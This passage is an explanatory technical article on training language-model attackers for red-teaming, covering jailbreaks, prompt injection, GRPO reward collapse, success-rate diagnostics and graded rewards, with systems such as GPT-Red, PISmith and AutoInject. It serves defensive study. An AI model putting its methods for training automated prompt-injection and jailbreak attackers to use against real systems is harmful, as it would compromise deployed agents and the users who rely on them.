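# Dense and sparse rewards for training adversarial language-model agents: when sparse rewards collapse to zero and comparisons stop meaning anything

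## How language-model attackers are trained, and what makes a reward sparse or dense

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before an outsider does. Human testers did most of the early red teaming of large language models, writing prompts by hand and noting which ones led a model to break its rules. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models to do this. A model trained this way is an adversarial language-model agent, or attacker. Its target is the model or agent it attacks, together with any filters and safeguards that protect that model or agent. A task is one attack goal in one setting, and an attempt is one output or episode the attacker produces for a task.

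Attackers mostly look for two kinds of failure. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer's policy forbids. A prompt injection diverts an agent from its user's request by hiding instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

Developers train attackers largely because people cannot produce attacks fast enough. OpenAI's page on its attacker, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes human exercises as slow to design and run, and as yielding too few examples to train a model to resist attacks. Agents that browse, read mail and edit code also offer more places to attack. Nikhil Kandpal, one of the system's creators, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows." The accompanying paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), adds that a model trained on a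 fixed collection of attacks overfits to the patterns in that collection and stays vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, and Wallace and colleagues say people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. The company then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys.

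### One training cycle

The GPT-Red training loop described by Wallace and colleagues is a good example because it is unusually complete. To set the task for each cycle, the training program samples an environment (a conversation, some files, a target), picks a spot where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker can send drafts to the target, read the responses and revise before it submits a final version. The program gives 0 to any submission that breaks the rules of the exercise. It inserts a valid submission into the chosen spot, lets the target continue from there, and scores what the target does. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

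The drafts and responses help the attacker within a single attempt, but only the score changes its weights, so the score limits what the attacker can learn from training. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the next token of examples it has seen, whereas reinforcement learning from feedback teaches it which whole responses are better. Reinforcement learning is attractive here because nobody has a stock of working attacks to imitate against a new target, but it is often easy to check whether an attack worked.

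GPT-Red trains by self-play against targets that are also learning, and that earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original job. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, use a simpler arrangement with a fixed target. The attacker can see the target's outputs but not its internals. They note that this makes difficulty harder to adjust than in mathematics, where a developer can sort the training problems from easy to hard, because the difficulty of prompt injection comes mostly from the target and its defences.

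### From a score to an update

The algorithms in question are policy gradient methods. The policy is the attacker itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over attempts y at a task x. Training aims to raise the expected reward J, and the direction in which to move the weights is

∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make attempt y more likely, R(y) is the reward for that attempt, and E is an average over attempts sampled from the attacker. Training samples some attempts, scores them, and changes the weights to make each one more likely in proportion to its score. The formula doesn't require access to the target's internals, so the target can be a black box and the score can be a yes or no. However, the update uses information only from attempts that the attacker sampled.

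Using the raw reward R(y) in the formula makes the updates noisy. If every reward is positive, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled attempt, and good attempts gain only because their push is larger. The usual fix is to replace R(y) with the advantage, R(y) − b, where the baseline b is roughly what an ordinary attempt at the same task would earn. Attempts that beat the baseline then become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update as long as b doesn't depend on the particular attempt, because the probabilities of all attempts sum to one and the baseline term therefore averages to zero.

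Older methods train a second network to predict the baseline, which is expensive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without it. The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight attempts include one success worth 1 and seven failures worth 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Multiplying all eight rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because only relative differences within the group matter. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update.

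### Two meanings of "dense"

The obvious response to a shortage of reward is to make the reward denser. Researchers use "denser" to mean either that rewards arrive more often within an attempt or that the scorer grades the outcome more finely.

Take a harmless invented task. An office agent must open a calendar, find a free room for eight people, book it, and send a confirmation to the organiser. Success means that all four things happen correctly. Four attempts fall short in different places:

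| Attempt | How far it got | Binary | Graded at the end | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never opened the calendar | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | Opened the calendar, then stopped | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | Found a suitable room but did not book it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| D | Booked the room, then wrote to the wrong person | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 |

Under the binary reward, the group gives GRPO no training signal. A graded score at the end of each attempt does provide one, with advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 for A to D. The agent still receives only one number per attempt, so the improvement comes entirely from the score's finer resolution.

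A single reward for the whole attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. In the end-of-attempt version of GRPO, every token shares the attempt's advantage, so D's misaddressed message gets the same +1.34 as its correct booking. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, in which a reward follows each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. With the table's sixteen step scores normalized together, D's booking step gets an advantage of about +0.52 and its misaddressed message about −0.77, so the update encourages the booking and discourages the error. Rewarding each step this way required someone to write a separate check for each one.

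Papers do not use "sparse" consistently. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes sparse rewards as a binary signal that arrives at the end of a response, which combines resolution and timing in one definition. *PISmith* uses "reward sparsity" to mean that success is rare because strong defences block most attempts. This last usage is the most helpful for diagnosing a training run. Under it, a binary reward at the end of an attempt is sparse when the target is strong enough that nearly every attempt earns zero, but not when the attacker succeeds half the time. Sparsity in this sense therefore depends on the attacker and the task, and cannot be determined from the reward function alone.

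A training run can have both problems at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning on real software bugs, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that fixed a bug so rarely that the rewards in nearly every group were all zero. The final reward also could not show which of about ten turns at the command line had mattered. Finer grading would address the first problem, and step-level credit would address the second. GPT-Red varies the resolution of the reward by type of task. Wallace and colleagues reward a prompt injection according to whether it achieved its goal within the rules, but they score jailbreaks with a rubric that measures how close the target's answer came to the worst possible one.

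### When step-level credit is zero as well

In the office example the step rewards came from checks on the steps themselves. Many step-level methods avoid writing such checks and estimate each step's worth from final outcomes. One of them, VinePPO, pauses an attempt at a given point, samples several continuations from there, and takes the share that succeed as the value V of that point. A step's advantage is then

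A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

A step that raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% earns +0.3, even if the attempt later fails. The method thus gives feedback on every step and needs only a binary test at the end. But if no continuation succeeds from any point, every estimated V is 0, and so every step earns 0. More frequent rewards do not fix a collapse if they all depend on a success that never occurs. In the office example, an agent that always misaddresses the confirmation would get no credit for finding the room, however many continuations the method sampled.

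Prakash and Buvanesh observed this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model had no successes at the start. VinePPO failed, as did Rewarding Progress, a related method that adds the final reward to step credit estimated from the continuations of a second model, the prover. Sampling more continuations for VinePPO did not help, and neither did training with both methods for about five times as long as with the baselines that used less compute. On a small graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20% success, both methods learned the task, and step-level credit let VinePPO learn it in fewer iterations than a plain variant of GRPO.

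In a further experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger provers that could already solve the hard graph about 65% and 85% of the time. Roughly half or more of the steps now had non-zero advantages, but the model still failed and often lapsed into repeating characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained, though they did not establish this. All of these results come from one small model on one synthetic puzzle, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods because no official code was available. The result about provers could well differ elsewhere, but the zero-minus-zero result is arithmetic and applies directly to attackers.

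### Attackers from 2022 to 2026

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work by training an attacker to draw offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. Its reward was graded, computed from a classifier's probability that a reply was offensive. The attacker never faced rewards that were all zero, because untrained prompting already succeeded 3.7% of the time and the attacker was fine-tuned on those successes before reinforcement learning began. The most aggressive version passed 40%, but 78% of its questions followed a single pattern, so later work sought more variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added exploration methods from reinforcement learning. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues,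 2024) gave each attack goal its own yes-or-no question, used a judge model's probability of "yes" as the reward, and added a bonus for attacks unlike earlier ones. It also extended the approach to prompt injections hidden in third-party text. In 2025, RL-Hammer applied GRPO to prompt injection and trained against an undefended and a defended target together, so that some attempts would succeed. *PISmith* followed in March 2026 with a binary reward and changes to GRPO meant to help the attacker learn more from rare successes. GPT-Red, which OpenAI published in July 2026, used about as much computation as the company's large reinforcement learning runs for production models. It also started from GPT-5.5, which by Wallace and colleagues' measurements already matched human red-teamers when limited to a single attack. Academic groups have much less computation and start from weaker models. *Climbing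 the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used PISmith to train a four-billion-parameter attacker directly against two versions of GPT-5.6. The attacker ended with a success rate of 0% on both, and RL-Hammer did no better.

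## When a success-or-failure reward gives nothing to learn from

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against GPT-5.6, and it finished with a success rate of 0%. That figure alone is weak evidence about the training method, because an attacker that earns zero reward on every training attempt will finish at 0% under almost any method that learns from a binary reward. Whether a run will earn only zeros is mostly a matter of arithmetic, much of which a developer can do before training starts.

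### What an all-failed group does to the update

An all-failed group gives GRPO no update, because no reward differs from the group mean. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Training programs avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, or by setting the advantage to 0 in this case, which Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, call the standard convention. *TRCA* (2026), a method for agents on long tasks, also sets the advantage to 0, so that numerical noise doesn't become an update. Either way, the computation spent on sampling and scoring the group is wasted. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GHPO*, add that the number of groups with a signal changes from one update to the next, which makes the remaining signal noisier.

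REINFORCE, the plainest policy gradient method, uses the raw reward with no baseline, so rewards of 0 again give an update of exactly zero. Scoring failure as −1 looks like an easy fix, because every failed attempt now pushes its own probability down and the weights do move. But every failure gets the same push, and equal pushes cancel when averaged over everything the attacker might write, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update alone. What remains is

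E[ R · ∇ log π ] = ∇p, with rewards 0 and 1

E[ R · ∇ log π ] = 2∇p, with rewards −1 and 1

where ∇p is the direction that raises the success rate p. The −1 doubles the length of the average step, as a higher learning rate would, and leaves its direction unchanged. There is also very little to double when success is rare, since ∇p equals p times the average log-probability gradient of the successful attempts.

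Scoring failures −1 instead of 0, however, makes the update much noisier. Suppose p is 0.001 and one update uses 1,000 attempts, of which about one succeeds. Assume that all the gradients have similar lengths and that those of successful attempts point roughly the same way. If failures score 0, the useful part of the update is about as large as the random part. If they score −1, the 999 failed attempts add noise, and the useful part is only about 6% as large as the random part. In GRPO the switch from 0 to −1 has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes it.

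A more elaborate fix has the same limit. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) get a nonzero update from all-failed groups by mixing invented positive rewards into the mean and standard deviation. With eight invented rewards added to eight real failures, their formula gives every failure the same advantage, about −0.81, so the update still does not rank one attempt above another. He and colleagues report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points on mathematics and acknowledge that the method biases the update. But they trained on problems of intermediate difficulty, and their method also gives all-correct groups a positive advantage, so the gains are poor evidence that it would help an attacker with no successes.

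Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, behaves differently because it uses a second network to produce V(s), an estimate of the final reward given the text s written so far. In the simplest version of PPO, a token written after s in a failed attempt gets the advantage 0 − V(s). If the estimate is wrongly 0.2, the token gets −0.2. These errors cancel on average because V(s) does not depend on which token comes next. The second network trains on the zero rewards too, so its estimates fall towards 0 and the advantages shrink with them.

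PPO's advantages usually also include the differences between successive value estimates, though, and the errors in those estimates do not cancel. A token that happens to raise a mistaken estimate gets positive credit, so for a while the attacker learns to produce tokens that raise an untrained network's estimates. If the program also rescales advantages to a standard deviation of one across the batch, even tiny errors can produce updates of ordinary size. A PPO run can therefore change the attacker a good deal even if no attack succeeds.

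### What moves the attacker when the reward does not

Many training objectives contain terms that don't depend on the reward. A KL penalty grows as the attacker's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model training started from. An entropy bonus encourages randomness in token choice. When every reward in a batch is equal, these terms make up the whole update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that on math problems where a 1.5-billion-parameter model got the same result on all 512 attempts, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated.

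The penalty has almost no effect on an attacker that has never succeeded, because that attacker is still nearly identical to its reference model. If an attacker learned something early and then met only all-failed groups, the penalty would pull it back towards its starting point, and its success rate would fall. An entropy bonus makes attempts more varied, which may eventually produce a success by luck, but it does not favour the variations that come closer to succeeding.

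The attacker uses the same weights for every task, so it can still improve at a task whose own groups always fail if it learns something transferable from other tasks in the batch. Training stalls completely only when no task in the batch has an informative group.

### How much a single success is worth

Let k of the G attempts in a group succeed. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G−k))/G. Putting these into GRPO's formula gives every success the advantage √((G−k)/k) and every failure the advantage −√(k/(G−k)). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what these add up to. Write s₊ for the average log-probability gradient of the successful attempts and s₋ for that of the failed ones. The group's update is then exactly

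update = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

The proof takes one line. The successes contribute (k/G) · √((G−k)/k) · s₊, which simplifies to σs₊, and the failures contribute −σs₋ in the same way. The bracket sets the direction, away from what failed and towards what worked. The factor in front is the standard deviation by which GRPO had divided. For a group of eight it takes these values:

| Successes in 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Factor σ |
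|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none sampled | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none sampled | 0 |

As a task gets harder, the signal from a group drops suddenly to zero rather than fading gradually. A group with one success has a factor two-thirds as large as an evenly split group, and a group with none has a factor of zero. Hard tasks suffer mostly because informative groups are rare, and much less because each informative group is weak. Because a lone success gets a large advantage, training can also narrow the attacker's variety around it. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Their factor is σ², so a lone success gives 44% of the maximum, and the drop to zero is smaller but just as sudden.

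The identity is exact for binary rewards and for the first update on freshly sampled attempts. It leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits the size of later updates. Bay and Yearick tested its consequences over time in a simulation of 6,000 one-parameter policies. These are much simpler than a language model, but the algebra does not depend on model size. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, also conclude that the update is largest at an even split, using an approximation that groups the gradients into two clusters.

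### The chance of seeing no signal

If each attempt on a task succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts is uninformative with probability

(1 − p)^G + p^G

The first term is the chance that all of them fail, and the second is the chance that all succeed. The last column below applies this to a run of 100 updates with 16 tasks each, which uses 1,600 groups of eight, or 12,800 attempts.

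| Success rate p | Uninformative, G = 8 | Uninformative, G = 64 | Informative groups expected in 1,600 groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 0% | 1,588 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | 911 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 124 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 94% | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.3 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the same formula to define a threshold success rate below which most groups carry no signal. For groups of eight, the threshold is about 8.3%, so most groups can lack a signal even when the model succeeds on nearly one attempt in twelve. The paper reports that 85% of groups had no signal at the worst point of training.

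Most of the gain from larger groups comes from the extra attempts. With p at 0.001 and the budget fixed at 12,800 attempts, 1,600 groups of eight yield about 13 informative groups, and 200 groups of 64 yield about 12. Successes this rare nearly always land in separate groups, however the developer divides the attempts.

When p = 0.0001, whether a training run receives any reward at all depends largely on luck. A run of 12,800 attempts has about a 28% chance (0.9999^12,800) of never succeeding, even though the expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p, or 10,000. The success rate does not improve before the first success because there is no reward to learn from. If a developer runs two equally good learning algorithms once each under these conditions, there is about a 40% chance that one run will see at least one success and the other will see none. The developer could easily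 attribute that difference to the algorithms.

### A check before training

All of these quantities depend on the initial success rates, which a developer can measure by freezing the attacker, sampling attempts on the actual training tasks, and counting the successes on each task separately. The attempts use the same prompt, sampling settings, target and grader as the planned run. Yin and colleagues made such a measurement before each stage of training and used it to choose the next target.

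The count that needs most care is zero. Observing no successes in n tries does not establish that p is zero, only that a large p is unlikely. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which n straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) derive the general form for any error rate. They train models to label cyber threat reports, where the correct answer may be one identifier among hundreds and a model can easily miss it in every attempt.

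A small sample of failures leaves a wide range of plausible success rates. Eight straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, at which 95% of groups of eight would be informative. Thirty are compatible with a rate as high as 9.5%, at which 55% of groups would be informative. It takes about 300 failures to lower the highest plausible rate to 1% and the corresponding share of informative groups to 8%. *GHPO* is an example of how overlooking this range can lead to a wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model failed to solve 52% of about 900,000 competition problems, and concluded that more than half the collection would probably produce zero-reward attempts and no useful gradient. Unless the model had many tries at each problem, it could probably solve some of the failed problems occasionally, and one success among failures is enough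 to make a group informative.

Pooling attempts across tasks narrows the plausible range only for the average success rate. If 50 tasks get 60 attempts each and all 3,000 fail, the average rate is probably below 0.1%. Any one of those tasks could still have a success rate of nearly 5%, and that task might be enough to get training started.

The next step is to turn the counts into an expected share of informative groups. Yin and colleagues write this share as an average over tasks:

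Λ = average over tasks of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^G − pᵢ^G ]

where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. The order of operations matters here. Averaging the success rates first and putting the result into the formula once can give a badly wrong answer. Consider three sets of tasks, each with an attack success rate (ASR, the share of all attempts that succeed) of 10%, and groups of eight:

| How the 10% arises | ASR | Informative groups |
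|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 57% |
| One task in five succeeds half the time, the rest never | 10% | 20% |
| One task in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% | 0% |

In the last case, the attacker can't learn from any task because it either always succeeds or always fails at it. Yet its ASR is the same as in the first case, where it would learn something from more than half the groups. Instead of estimating Λ in practice, Yin and colleagues used an easier proxy and checked whether the ASR on the training tasks was above zero. This works as a quick screen, since an ASR of exactly zero over many attempts is a bad sign. But a positive ASR can mislead if all the successes come from a few easy tasks. Counting successes per task would reveal this and requires no extra attempts.

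With enough attempts per task, a developer can draw groups from the recorded attempts instead of using the formula. If a task has 64 recorded attempts with one success, a random group of eight includes that success 12.5% of the time. Bay and Yearick compared the two approaches on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 recorded attempts each by an eight-billion-parameter model. Drawing groups of eight directly gave 43% uninformative groups, and the formula gave 44%. In this collection, 4.0% of the problems had no successes in 64 attempts and 7.2% had no failures, so impossible and trivial tasks do occur together in real training data. Both approaches treat a task with no recorded success as impossible, so it is sensible to recompute Λ with the plausible upper limit for such tasks and report the range.

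If Λ is 0.8% and each update covers 16 tasks, an informative group will appear about once every eight updates. Such a run might learn, but its learning curve will be flat at first, and stopping after 20 updates would be premature. If Λ is so low that the whole run should contain only one or two informative groups, tuning the learning rate more carefully will not help.

The same idea can be applied during training. Kim and colleagues give each problem a pilot batch of 8 to 32 attempts and spend the rest of the budget only on problems with a pilot success rate between 0.125 and 0.75. Problems outside that range return in a later pass, unless the model solved them in every pilot attempt. On mathematics, this matched GRPO's accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer attempts. But eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a hard task's success rate. A task with a true success rate of 5% fails all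 eight about two-thirds of the time, and against a strong target, most of the useful tasks may have success rates that low.

### What to log during training

Standard training curves can fail to show a collapse. At the first update on a fresh group, GRPO's loss without the KL penalty is the negative of the average advantage. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so this loss is zero whether the group is informative or failed throughout. A flat success rate could mean either that the attacker is learning slowly or that it is receiving no signal. The following quantities distinguish these cases, and the training program already has the data for nearly all of them.

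| Quantity | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of groups in which every attempt failed | Collapse to zero |
| Share of groups in which every attempt succeeded | Tasks that have become too easy |
| Share of attempts with zero reward | Together with the first row, whether successes cluster on a few tasks |
| Informative groups so far, for each task | Tasks that have never contributed to an update |
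| Size of the KL and entropy terms | Whether movement in the weights comes from the reward |
| A sample of successes checked by hand | Grading errors that pass for a signal |

Several papers have measured how common the problem is, mostly on mathematics and code. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model with groups of four on 200 short programming exercises from the MBPP benchmark. They found that 83% of attempts earned zero and that 74% of groups had all-zero advantages. The model spent about 600 steps without reward before it began to learn. If every exercise had a steady 17% success rate, only about 48% of groups would have all-zero advantages. The observed 74% means that successes were concentrated on the easier exercises or in the later part of training, and probably both.

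He et al. propose the advantage collapse rate, which is the fraction of groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of practically zero. They report rates of 28% to 45% on mathematics, though they define the rate as a share of groups and sometimes describe it as a share of training batches. Across 245 training configurations, the early collapse rate accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This makes it a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that collapse caused the low accuracy, because the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, which directly affect both.

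The collapse rate also combines groups in which every attempt failed with groups in which every attempt succeeded, though the two call for opposite responses. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found uniform groups in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps on mathematics problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, which the paper takes as a sign that models do not outgrow the problem. Without separate counts, the rise could also mean that the model was mastering its training problems, since that produces more all-correct groups, as Bay and Yearick's simulation showed. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) examined the average reward of its uniform groups, for agents that operate phone interfaces, and found that collapse after training was worst where nearly every attempt succeeded.

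*Selective Rollout* (2026) shows the opposite trend on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks for agents. The share of uniform groups averaged 42% but swung between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next. It drifted slowly downwards, which the paper attributes to mixed groups replacing all-failed ones as the agent learned. An attacker facing a strong target starts in a similar position, so the share of all-failed groups is the measure to track. The wide swings are a reason to average it over many updates before drawing a conclusion.

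Informative groups are necessary for learning from the reward but do not guarantee it, so counting them for each task helps to show whether a shortage explains slow improvement. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted them for mathematics problems, using groups of eight. Slow-improving problems contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 3.13 for problems the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones. But each of the 156 problems examined contributed in at least one of the five runs, and 22% of them contributed to at least as many steps as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

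Some groups only appear to be informative. If every attempt in a group failed but the grader wrongly passes one, the rewards are no longer equal and GRPO produces a full-sized update. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that random grading errors create such false differences in 15% of groups of eight attempts with the same true outcome when the error rate is 2%, and in 34% when it is 5%. A failure that the grader wrongly passes gets an advantage of about +2.5, as large as a real lone success would. This is a serious problem for attackers because real successes are so rare at the start. With a true success rate of 0.1% and a grader that wrongly passes 2% of failures, there are about 20 false successes for every real one. Random errors mostly cancel over time, but a grader that consistently passes one kind of failure will train the attacker to produce it. If a run's rewards rise above zero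 very early, its first recorded successes are therefore worth checking.

When the reward has more than two levels, failed attempts in a group can earn different rewards even if none is fully correct. Some of Alam and colleagues' tasks give partial credit, so they track the share of groups with no fully correct attempt separately from the zero-solve fraction, which is the share of groups whose best attempt earned exactly 0. Their method for supplying worked examples on hard tasks lowered the zero-solve fraction in all four models they trained. For one model, increasing the group size from 8 to 12 also lowered it, but the average benchmark score was 53.9, against 56.0 with groups of eight. They trained each version once, so the difference could be chance, but fewer all-zero groups evidently did not guarantee a better model.

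*Where Groups Split* (2026) notes that the live rate, its term for the share of groups that carry a signal, becomes a worse diagnostic once rewards give partial credit. Almost any graded score will differ slightly between attempts, so nearly every group will count as informative from the first step, even if the attacker never fully succeeds. After a switch to a graded reward, the share of groups with at least one full success needs to be plotted separately.

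## Building a reward that ranks failed attempts

In the office example, a graded score let GRPO rank four failed attempts. Whether such a ranking helps depends on what the grades measure. Suppose the scorer gives each attempt a grade g between 0 and 1 as well as recording whether it succeeded. In an all-failed group, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average update points along ∇E[g], the direction that raises the average grade. The developer wants to move along ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate. A small step along the first raises the success rate only if

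∇E[g] · ∇p > 0

Changes to the agent that improve its grades must, on balance, also make success more likely. A crude grade can meet this condition, but even a precise grade can fail if it measures something that success doesn't depend on. A group of attempts that all failed can't show whether the grades meet this condition, because it contains no successes to check them against.

### What a grade can measure

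Most graded rewards rely on one of four kinds of evidence:

| Grade | What the scorer must observe | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference output | The target's output and an example of the desired output | An example for every task | Outputs that resemble the example but have a different effect |
| Milestones reached | Events during the attempt, such as tool calls | A separate check for each milestone | Progress between milestones, and routes that skip them |
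| Rubric or judge score | The target's reply, the attempt, or both | A model call per attempt, and human grades to test the judge | Anything the rubric omits or the judge misreads |
| Comparison with the best attempt so far | Two attempts and the goal | A model call per comparison | How far the better attempt still is from success |

A similarity score takes little compute once there is an example to compare against, but someone has to supply that example. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier method for rewriting search queries, whose similarity terms needed a correct answer for every query. Shared wording is also a poor predictor of effect. If the reference is "Room 4 is booked at 15:00 for eight people", the reply "Room 4 is not booked at 15:00 for eight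 people" contains every word of the reference but contradicts it.

Some jailbreak methods use a related score, the log-probability that the target opens its reply by agreeing. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains why this works poorly for prompt injection. An injection succeeds only if the target calls a particular tool with the correct arguments, and a target that is more likely to agree is not necessarily closer to making that call. The score also requires the target's token probabilities, which a black-box attacker may not have.

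Milestones avoid the problem of wording because they record events. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them in *AMDKernelVault* to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles and a further 1.0 if its output is numerically correct. A correct kernel that runs s times as fast as the baseline also earns a speed bonus of 0.375 × (log₂ s)², capped at 1.5. Doubling the baseline speed earns 0.375, and the bonus reaches its cap at four times the baseline speed. A kernel that compiles but gives wrong answers therefore scores higher than one that doesn't compile.

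This separation helps only if some attempts in the group compile and others don't. If no attempt in the group is correct, the earlier formula for uninformative groups applies with the compilation rate in place of the success rate. When either 1% or 99% of attempts compile, 92% of groups of eight therefore provide no training signal. A milestone is useful when the attacker currently reaches it some of the time, and a long task may need several, so that the attacker starts to reach a new one as an earlier one becomes routine.

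Liu and colleagues report that the compilation credit raised the share of samples with a usable signal from near zero to about 44%. A credit of 0.2 also worked, although 0.4 gave more signal early on. They do not give accuracy figures for these reward choices, so the evidence is more about the training signal than the final model's performance. At their illustrative success rate of 6%, a binary reward would make 39% of groups of eight informative, so the near-zero figure presumably comes from harder tasks or an earlier stage of training.

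### Rubrics and judges

Many failed attempts have no natural milestones, so developers ask a model to grade them. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) was an early graded scale for jailbreaks. Its grader decides whether the target refused and, if not, rates how specific and convincing the reply is. A refusal scores 0 however close the attempt came to succeeding. Against a target that refuses every time, this scale gives GRPO no more training signal than a binary reward does.

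A classifier's probability can distinguish between two replies that are both labelled safe. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, train an attacker for multi-turn conversations with scores from LlamaGuard, a model that labels text safe or unsafe. The reward for a turn is the harm score of the target's reply minus that of the attacker's message. To spread credit within a message, Belaire and colleagues mask some of its tokens and estimate how much the outcome depends on them. The harm score is available for any reply, but it measures harmfulness in general, so a reply can score highly without serving the goal of the task.

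Bansal and colleagues built a more specific grader from a fixed amount of expert time. It scores a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites as 0, 1 or 2 and explained their grades. The researchers used the explanations to write a rubric with four criteria: preserving the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping key names and numbers (0.25), adding specific terms (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 2, and the researchers checked its totals against expert grades they had held back. The final reward combines this total with a graded retrieval score, which is higher when more of the top search results contain the answer and when those results rank higher.

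Before training, the researchers measured how many groups of eight rewrites had unequal rewards. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each reward:

| Reward | Groups with unequal rewards | Answer in top three results after training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |

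The retrieval score alone produced six times as many informative groups as the binary reward, yet the trained model did no better than submitting the question unchanged. One possible reason is that the retrieval score penalizes dropping the question's words, and copying the question avoids that penalty. Adding the rubric barely changed the number of informative groups but improved the results by about two percentage points, so the content of the reward mattered separately from its density. Two judge models that were not used in training and did not see the rubric also preferred the answers built on the resulting searches.

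These results are weaker evidence about an attacker with no successes. Bansal and colleagues found that only 18% of groups earned all zeros under the binary reward. If that measurement is comparable with the 6.5% in the table, about three-quarters of the groups contained only successes, and the graded reward was mostly ranking rewrites that had already worked.

### AutoInject's reward, step by step

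AutoInject, the system in *Learning to Inject*, grades attempts by comparison. Its attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes short additions to a prompt injection. Each task pairs an attack goal with a user's request in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel work, and the attacker may test up to 260 candidates on the target per task. One update works as follows:

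1. The attacker writes eight candidates for the same task.
2. The program runs each candidate against the target. It records a success score for the attack goal and a utility score for whether the target also completed the user's request.
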